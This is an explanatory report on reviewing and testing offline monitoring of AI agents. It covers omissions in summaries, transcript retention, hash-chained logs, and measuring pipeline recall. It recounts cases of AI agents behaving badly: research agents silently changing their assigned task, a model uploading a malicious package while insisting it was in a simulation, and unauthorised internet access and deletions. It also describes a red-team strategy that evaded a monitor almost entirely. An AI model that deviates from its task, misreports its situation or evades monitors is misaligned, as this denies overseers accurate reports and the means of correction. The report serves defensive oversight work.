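They came closest when they added the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks based on real problems. In one task, checks of an online service had passed only because they reused a stored response. With the graph and a set of review instructions, Codex found this and told the user that the live connection remained untested. Without the graph and instructions, Codex did not disclose the main problem in any of the five tasks. These are demonstrations on selected cases, and the review instructions may explain some of the improvement.

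### What a link can't reveal

Links can't reveal what a summary omits, because an omitted fact has no link. This limit applies to the citations in Anthropic's usage reports, and it would apply even to perfect citations. If a summary of a 200-step run contains eight statements with two links each, a reviewer who follows every link sees at most 16 steps, or 8% of the run, all chosen by the summariser.

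Reviewers therefore need ways to find evidence in the transcript without starting from the summary. Besides making random checks, they can start from the user's instructions or from a script-generated list of every file the agent changed. People who notice damage, such as a missing folder, should also be able to search the transcripts for the run that caused it.

An incident at Anthropic shows why reviewers need access to the raw evidence. According to the commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), several Claude agents were doing legitimate safety research, looking for training data that seems harmless to monitors but makes a model misbehave. One agent became uneasy about the task, decided to refine existing methods instead of looking for new ones, and wrote this in a notebook the agents shared. Other agents followed its example.

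The researchers mainly watched automated scores, the finished datasets and summaries, and the scores continued to look normal. After three days, someone thought progress was slow and opened the notebook, where the agents had stated their decision. Anyone on the project could have read it earlier, so better links in the summaries would have made little difference. The researchers needed a reason to open the notebook, and the reporting system had not given them one.

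Reviewers also need to be able to open tool results without the agent's commentary. Anthropic studied a hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic showed other copies of the model each tool result alone, they were much more likely to recognise a real system.

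The model's reasoning also misled new monitors that Anthropic tested. These monitors read the chain of thought and would have missed this incident because they concluded from it that no real harm was occurring. Anthropic had relied on the same reasoning in July, when it reported that Claude seemed to believe its targets were simulated. It later wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims based only on what the model said it believed.

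### Two returns to stored conversations

A company can follow up a new suspicion only if it still has the raw record. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for unintended internet access only because it had kept them. The company's monitors checked only 0.2% of the type of traffic in which the incidents occurred, according to the commentary at ai.rud.is (2026), so most incidents would have had no flag or summary for a reviewer to start from.

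Events outside the monitoring system prompted each stage of the search. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed its first three incidents only in a review that followed OpenAI's disclosures. It came across the transcripts of the fourth while gathering material to share with METR. The fourth incident happened in January and Anthropic found it in August, so a policy of deleting transcripts after 90 days would have destroyed the evidence before then.

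The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale. But the two-stage method makes smaller searches affordable. The imaginary company's agents produce about 110 billion tokens a year. If a model charges $1 per million tokens, reading them all costs $110,000. If a simple text search first rules out 98%, as Anthropic's first scan did, having the model read the rest costs about $2,200. The saving would be far smaller for a question such as "Did any agent act without permission?", which a text search can't narrow down.

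The other case concerns conversations with Claude, not agent runs, but the failure could affect any monitoring system. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the failure, which Anthropic disclosed in the August risk report. The company has classifiers that should stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off their blocking on platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on the models. It also turned off the logging, so any flags went unrecorded and never reached a reviewer.

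Anyone who checked the list of flags during those 11 months would have found none from these platforms, which would have suggested there was nothing to flag. To find out what had happened, Anthropic had to return to about 133 million stored exchanges. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from other deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

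This is reassuring to the extent that Sonnet 5 recognised dangerous conversations. The Next Web mentions no human check of the conversations it passed over, so any dangerous ones it missed would have gone unnoticed. Anthropic could run the search because the conversations were still stored, even though the setting had disabled the flags, and it could repeat the search with a better model. The run in which a sub-agent deleted many jobs was not logged, so it cannot be searched in this way.

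The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* concludes that the switch for blocking should never control logging. It also suggests having an independent service issue a receipt for each request, so that software can compare the number of requests with the number of monitoring records. In the contractor case, this comparison could have revealed the missing records on the first day.

### Can the reviewer trust the log?

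A reviewer who opens the raw record also needs to know that nobody has altered it. Shah and Kathrotia propose a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of data, and changing the data changes the fingerprint. In a chain, the fingerprint of each record also covers the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is record i, hᵢ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. If someone edits step 88 to hide a deletion, h₈₈ and all later fingerprints calculated from it no longer match. An auditor who recalculates the chain can see where the mismatch begins.

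Someone who controls the whole store could edit the step and recalculate every later fingerprint. Cutting off the end of the log would also leave a valid, shorter chain. A company can guard against both by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to someone who has no access to the store, such as an auditor. Shah and Kathrotia's analysis doesn't cover an operator who can rewrite the store or a harness that an attacker has taken over. They also leave two problems unsolved: actions through channels the harness doesn't log, and floods of events that overwhelm it.

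A valid hash chain proves that the records are the ones the harness wrote, but not that the harness wrote everything it should have. If Anthropic had kept its classifier flags in a hash chain, the chain for the contractor platforms would have been valid even though it contained no flags. Companies therefore need both a hash chain and a count of the records. Neither has to slow the agent much. Shah and Kathrotia tested their system on 240 runs with planted faults, and the checks that didn't use a model added only microseconds.

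### Privacy, access and the cost of keeping transcripts

Complete transcripts can contain customers' messages, medical details, passwords and unpublished code. Keeping them for a year is useful to investigators but also makes the store attractive to thieves. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Code already had gaps for privacy reasons.

Shah and Kathrotia suggest separating the audit trail from the sensitive text. The trail would hold fixed identifiers as keyed hashes, which are fingerprints that nobody can calculate without a secret key. An ordinary hash gives weak protection to identifiers such as phone numbers, because an attacker can hash every possible number and look for a match. The full text would stay in an encrypted or access-restricted store. If a company hashed customer numbers with a key, a reviewer could find every run involving a particular customer without reading any messages,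 then request the few relevant passages.

Access rules have to let reviewers reach the evidence as quickly as the review requires. A company could let reviewers open the passages around a flagged step immediately, record who opened them and why, and require a second person's approval only for wider searches. Automatically removing names and passwords would reduce exposure further, but it can also remove evidence. A reviewer checking whether an agent sent one patient's results to another needs to know whether the two names differ, so the software should replace each name with the same label every time it appears instead of blanking it out.

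Storing text costs little. At about four bytes per token, the imaginary company's transcripts take up 1.2 gigabytes a day, or about 440 gigabytes a year. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping a year of transcripts costs about $9 a month. Screenshots would cost more, because at 100 half-megabyte images per run, a year's worth would take up about 180,000 gigabytes and cost around $3,650 a month. For most companies, the main concerns with long retention are likely to be security, legal obligations and the privacy of the people in the transcripts.

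How long to keep transcripts depends on how late problems come to light. A 90-day limit would have erased about eight of the 11 months of transcripts by the time Anthropic discovered the classifier gap. Anthropic (2026) said in the April change notes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for managing severe risks) that it had completed an internal report on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. One compromise would be to keep everything for a few months, then only the audit trail, a random sample and any transcript connected with an open case. This would protect privacy and save money, but later searches like the one for internet access could miss rare incidents because the sample might not include them.

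Outside reviewers usually depend on what the company chooses to show them. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about its first three incidents, the office of US Rep. Casar listed questions the company had not fully answered, including what instructions the models had received, what their reasoning showed and whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no other incidents (there was a fourth). Anthropic later published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement that gives METR at least eight weeks of access, compared with the six days that outside investigators spent at OpenAI. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are free to share confidential information. Its investigators can therefore look for cases that Anthropic did not select in its own searches.

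## How can a pipeline be tested for what it loses?

A search of stored transcripts can find violations that a monitoring pipeline missed, but it doesn't show how often the pipeline misses them. A company can measure this rate in four main ways, each of which leaves some kinds of loss undetected.

### Rating summaries against the originals

The simplest test is to give people a summary and its transcript and ask what the summary left out or got wrong, as Anthropic did for computer use. Raters work on real activity and can notice losses that nobody anticipated. They should list the important facts in the transcript before they read the summary, because the summary might influence what they consider important.

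The main weakness of rating a random sample of summaries is that violations are rare. If raters check 500 summaries and 1% of runs contain a violation, only about five of the summaries cover a run with one. The summariser could get all five wrong and still score 99%. A high average on ordinary runs is therefore weak evidence about violations, and even weaker evidence about an agent that deliberately commits them in the runs the summariser handles worst. A company can add runs with known violations to the sample, but it should report their scores separately.

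### Planting known facts

In a planting test, a tester adds a fact, such as a step that turns off a fraud check, to a real transcript and then looks for it in the summary. Because the tester knows what to look for, nobody has to read the whole transcript, and the tester can repeat the test hundreds of times with different facts, positions and lengths. The tester should also summarise the unaltered transcript to see how often the summariser reports problems that aren't there.

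Before passing an account, the scorer has to check that it mentions the problem and that a reader would understand how serious the problem is. In the pilot with buried risks, one account mentioned the missing backup but labelled it low urgency.

The surrounding text also affects the result. Anthropic's April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), described earlier, includes a test on 20 difficult cases. The monitor flagged 87% of attempts when it saw the cases alone, and 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. This test measured flags, but summarisers also tend to keep fewer facts as transcripts grow. A company whose agents run for days should plant facts in transcripts of that length.

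Editing a transcript to plant a fact can introduce a contradiction, which may draw attention to that fact. For example, the tester might add a step that deletes a folder, while a later step still reads from it. Planting also tests only the kinds of fact that someone thought to plant. In the earlier example, nobody in May would have tested whether summaries named the translation service, because the company didn't ban it until June.

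### Comparing decisions

A summary can omit hundreds of facts harmlessly if the reviewer would make the same decision without them. To measure whether omissions change decisions, a company can randomly assign reviewers to judge each case from either the summary or the transcript. No reviewer should judge the same case both ways, because they would remember it.

Suppose 40 cases contain a known violation. Transcript readers escalate 32 of them, and summary readers escalate 24. Summary readers therefore miss 16 cases, including eight that transcript readers also miss. Better summaries would mainly help with the other eight. With so few cases, however, the 95% interval for the difference in escalation rates runs from roughly zero to 40 percentage points. With 200 cases and the same rates, it would run from 11 to 29.

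A single rate of agreement between the two groups would be misleading. At the imaginary company, 495 of the 575 flagged runs are harmless, so a reviewer who closed every case unread would agree with a perfect transcript reader 86% of the time. The company should report agreement separately for violations and harmless runs. It also needs cases whose correct answers it knows independently, since transcript readers can be wrong.

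### Sending cases through the whole pipeline

An end-to-end test introduces a staged violation where a real one would start, mixes it with ordinary traffic and records whether a reviewer escalates it. The reviewers don't know which cases are tests, but someone outside the team must know so they can stop the response before it disrupts anything.

The test should begin with live activity rather than a stored flag, as the failure on Anthropic's contractor platforms shows. One setting there turned off both blocking and logging, and the classifier could still have passed a test on its own. Anthropic's own teams produced most of the high-risk conversations that The Next Web describes, and checking whether these led to flags would probably have revealed the fault.

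In the closest test Anthropic described in April, staff added five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic. The second stage surfaced four of them, but the test didn't measure what a researcher would have decided. Four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. Anthropic had not run a similar test on its other monitor's second stage, and it regularly changed the filters without checking the effect on recall. A company can check this by rerunning a fixed set of cases after each change.

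A test's result depends heavily on which violations the testers stage. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring. By Anthropic's scoring, 7.5 of 10 attack strategies largely failed against the current monitor. But the monitor caught about 0% of attempts that used the best strategy, which an average over all ten would hide.

Real incidents make more realistic test cases, but there are few of them. Anthropic reran its recent cybersecurity incidents through several monitors. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifiers from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. New offline monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts was also a small test of this kind, and it found all four incidents the company already knew about. At 95% confidence, that result supports only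 a recall above 47%, and all four incidents came from hacking tests built by the same partner.

End-to-end tests are also slow. Reviewers who see many staged violations may become more alert than usual, so the company has to limit how many it stages. At two a week, 100 results would take about a year. Tests of single stages are useful in the meantime, but their results are easy to combine wrongly.

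### Why the stages need a joint test

Suppose a monitor flags 90% of violations, a filter keeps 80% of those and reviewers escalate 70% of what they see. The pipeline then catches

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

or 50.4% of violations, although no single stage looks that poor. Improving the monitor from 90% to 99% would raise the total only to 55.4%. Improving the reviewers from 70% to 90% would raise it to 64.8%. A company that publishes only its monitor's score may be describing the stage that loses least.

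Multiplying the rates works only if the company measures each one on cases that passed the previous stage. Suppose it tests each stage separately on the same 100 violations, and the stages miss 10, 20 and 30. If the stages miss the same difficult cases, so that the third stage's 30 misses include all the others, the pipeline loses 30 violations. If no two stages miss the same case, it loses 60. Recall could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, and only a joint test would narrow that range.

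Coverage also affects how many violations a pipeline catches. As calculated earlier, if 0.2% of steps are sampled, a 100-step run has an 18% chance of being checked at least once. If the example pipeline received such runs, and one check anywhere in the run were enough, it would catch about 9% of violations.

Anthropic argues, as a reason for optimism, that a model willing to attack would probably do so more than once. If an agent makes three attempts and the pipeline has an independent 50.4% chance of catching each, the probability of catching at least one is 1 − 0.496³, or 88%. The argument is reasonable for reckless behaviour that recurs in different forms, but it fails if every attempt uses the same blind spot, as with METR's best strategy, or if the first attempt does irreversible harm.

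### What outsiders can learn from published figures

In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), the AI governance research organisation GovAI assesses what companies publish about monitoring that happens after an agent has acted. As far as GovAI knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about such monitoring, and outsiders could not assess how effective either company's system was overall.

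Anthropic and OpenAI both test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions a misaligned agent might take. GovAI found that Anthropic reported how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. It also considered OpenAI's comparison with employees' reports weak evidence, since employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour.

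GovAI made five recommendations. The table compares them with what the two companies appear to have made public by early December 2026.

| GovAI's recommendation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Report the share of model output monitored in each type of deployment | Rates for five types of internal traffic | More than 99.9% of internal coding traffic in March, and a list of the areas its October system covers |
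| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Four of five in one small test, and some results for the second stage | No figure |
| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | No figure | No figure |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | No figure | About 30 minutes in a replay, and 15 minutes in one real case |
| Make synthetic attacks similar to plausible real ones | Describes several test sets, including METR's attacks | Replayed the Hugging Face incident |

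The companies have filled some of the gaps, but they have not disclosed the most important figure, which is the share of flagged violations that reviewers escalate. Without it, outsiders cannot calculate how many violations the whole pipeline catches. The August results that Mowshowitz describes are useful but cover only Anthropic's second stage, which sometimes removed most of the true positives. Violations could also be lost during human review, since Anthropic's reviewers have wrongly dismissed correct flags about training environments.

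### Reading runs that nobody flagged

Staged violations can only test for misbehaviour that someone has imagined. To find other kinds, reviewers can read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If a share p of these transcripts contain a violation, the chance that n random ones contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

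p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Finding no violations in 300 transcripts therefore supports a rate below about 1%. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 transcripts.

Even with a bound of 1%, the monitor could miss more violations than it catches. The imaginary company has 9,425 unflagged runs a day, so 1% of them would be 94 missed violations, compared with the 80 its monitor catches. A sample of 300 with no violations would therefore show only that the monitor's recall is at least 46%. The monitor actually misses 20 violations a day, and a sample of 300 would contain none of them about half the time. A sample of 3,000 with no violations would support a recall of at least 89%, but reading it would take one person about 560 working days, compared with 56 for the smaller sample.

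The bound assumes that the company selects transcripts at random from all its unflagged runs. Runs that the company did not log can't enter the sample, and others are easy to overlook, as Anthropic did in its first search for incidents. If the company samples individual actions instead of whole runs, a run with 1,000 actions is far more likely to enter the sample than one with ten, so the result no longer describes the share of runs.

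The other assumption is that reviewers recognise a violation when they read it. If they recognise only 13 in every 24, the rate at which participants recognised wrong answers in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, finding no violations in a sample of 300 supports a bound of about 1.8% instead of 1%. No sample size gives a bound for violations that a single transcript can't reveal, such as some sandbagging. Random reading is also unlikely to find one act of sabotage in a million runs. A company worried about such rare acts should sample more heavily wherever a single act could do the most damage.

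Anthropic's researchers have done some reading of this kind, spending tens of hours on transcripts from training and from automated tests of behaviour. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by methods that don't depend on a model's scores, including random sampling and text searches, and did not see many important misses. However, Anthropic didn't say how many transcripts were chosen at random, so outsiders can't calculate a bound on the miss rate. The review also did not cover agents that staff use in their daily work.

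At OpenAI, people see only the internal coding interactions that appear problematic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. OpenAI argues that this helps limit broader human review, which does benefit privacy, but it also means that people don't read a random sample. In the October system, another AI model does the random 5% check.

### Why models should not certify the test

Models can write test cases and score summaries far more cheaply than people can, but they can miss flaws in the test itself. Xu reports that this happened with an early version of the benchmark on leaks between users. The benchmark was meant to contain exchanges that gave no clue about whether the assistant had stated the user's own data or someone else's. Xu wrote a pair of values by hand for each of 40 domains, such as a type of personal detail. Two frontier models, acting as judges, approved all 40 pairs without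 raising any concerns.

A simple count showed that they were wrong. In 28 of the pairs, the two values could be ranked, for example by size or date. The other user's value was larger, later or higher-ranking in 25 of them. If the order had been random, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 36,000 tries. A monitor could therefore beat chance by blocking large values, without any understanding of privacy.

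When Xu rebuilt the benchmark with the random procedure described earlier, three findings did not hold. One model had seemed unable to score above 50%, but it reached 79% on the new version. Reasoning had appeared to make oversight worse, but this effect reversed. Monitors that received the user's true stored value fell from an average of 90% to 68.2%, because some of their earlier success came from the accidental clue.

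Each pair looked plausible on its own, and Xu saw the bias only after comparing them. A test of summaries could have a similar bias, for instance if every transcript with a planted violation were slightly longer than the rest. A company can look for such clues by checking whether a simple program can pick out the test cases from their length, date or wording. It can also include a control that nobody should be able to pass, such as summaries from which the tester has removed every trace of the planted fact. If readers still do better than chance on the control, the test contains a clue. Xu's exchanges with a TV of 0 were a control of this kind.

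### Figures for a public report

A useful report would give counts as well as percentages, so that outsiders can calculate the uncertainty. The table uses invented results for a company with the 50.4% pipeline described earlier.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Share of runs monitored, by type of use | 100% of coding runs, 25% of research runs |
| Staged violations at each stage | 200 entered, 180 flagged, 144 kept by the filter, 101 escalated |
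| Recall of the whole pipeline on monitored runs, with a 95% interval | 50.5% (44% to 57%) |
| Result for the most successful attack strategy | 2 of 20 escalated |
| Harmless runs that reach reviewers | 120 a week |
| Time from violation to human decision | Median of 5 hours, with one in ten taking over 3 days |
| Random review of unflagged runs | 3,000 read, 6 violations found |
| Changes since the test | Filter updated twice, full test repeated once |

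A company can publish these counts without helping attackers by leaving out the attack strategies. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic withheld specific weaknesses from the public version of its report to keep them out of search indexes and training data. A company could also show the staged violations to outside reviewers in confidence, so that they could judge whether the test cases resemble attacks a capable agent might attempt.
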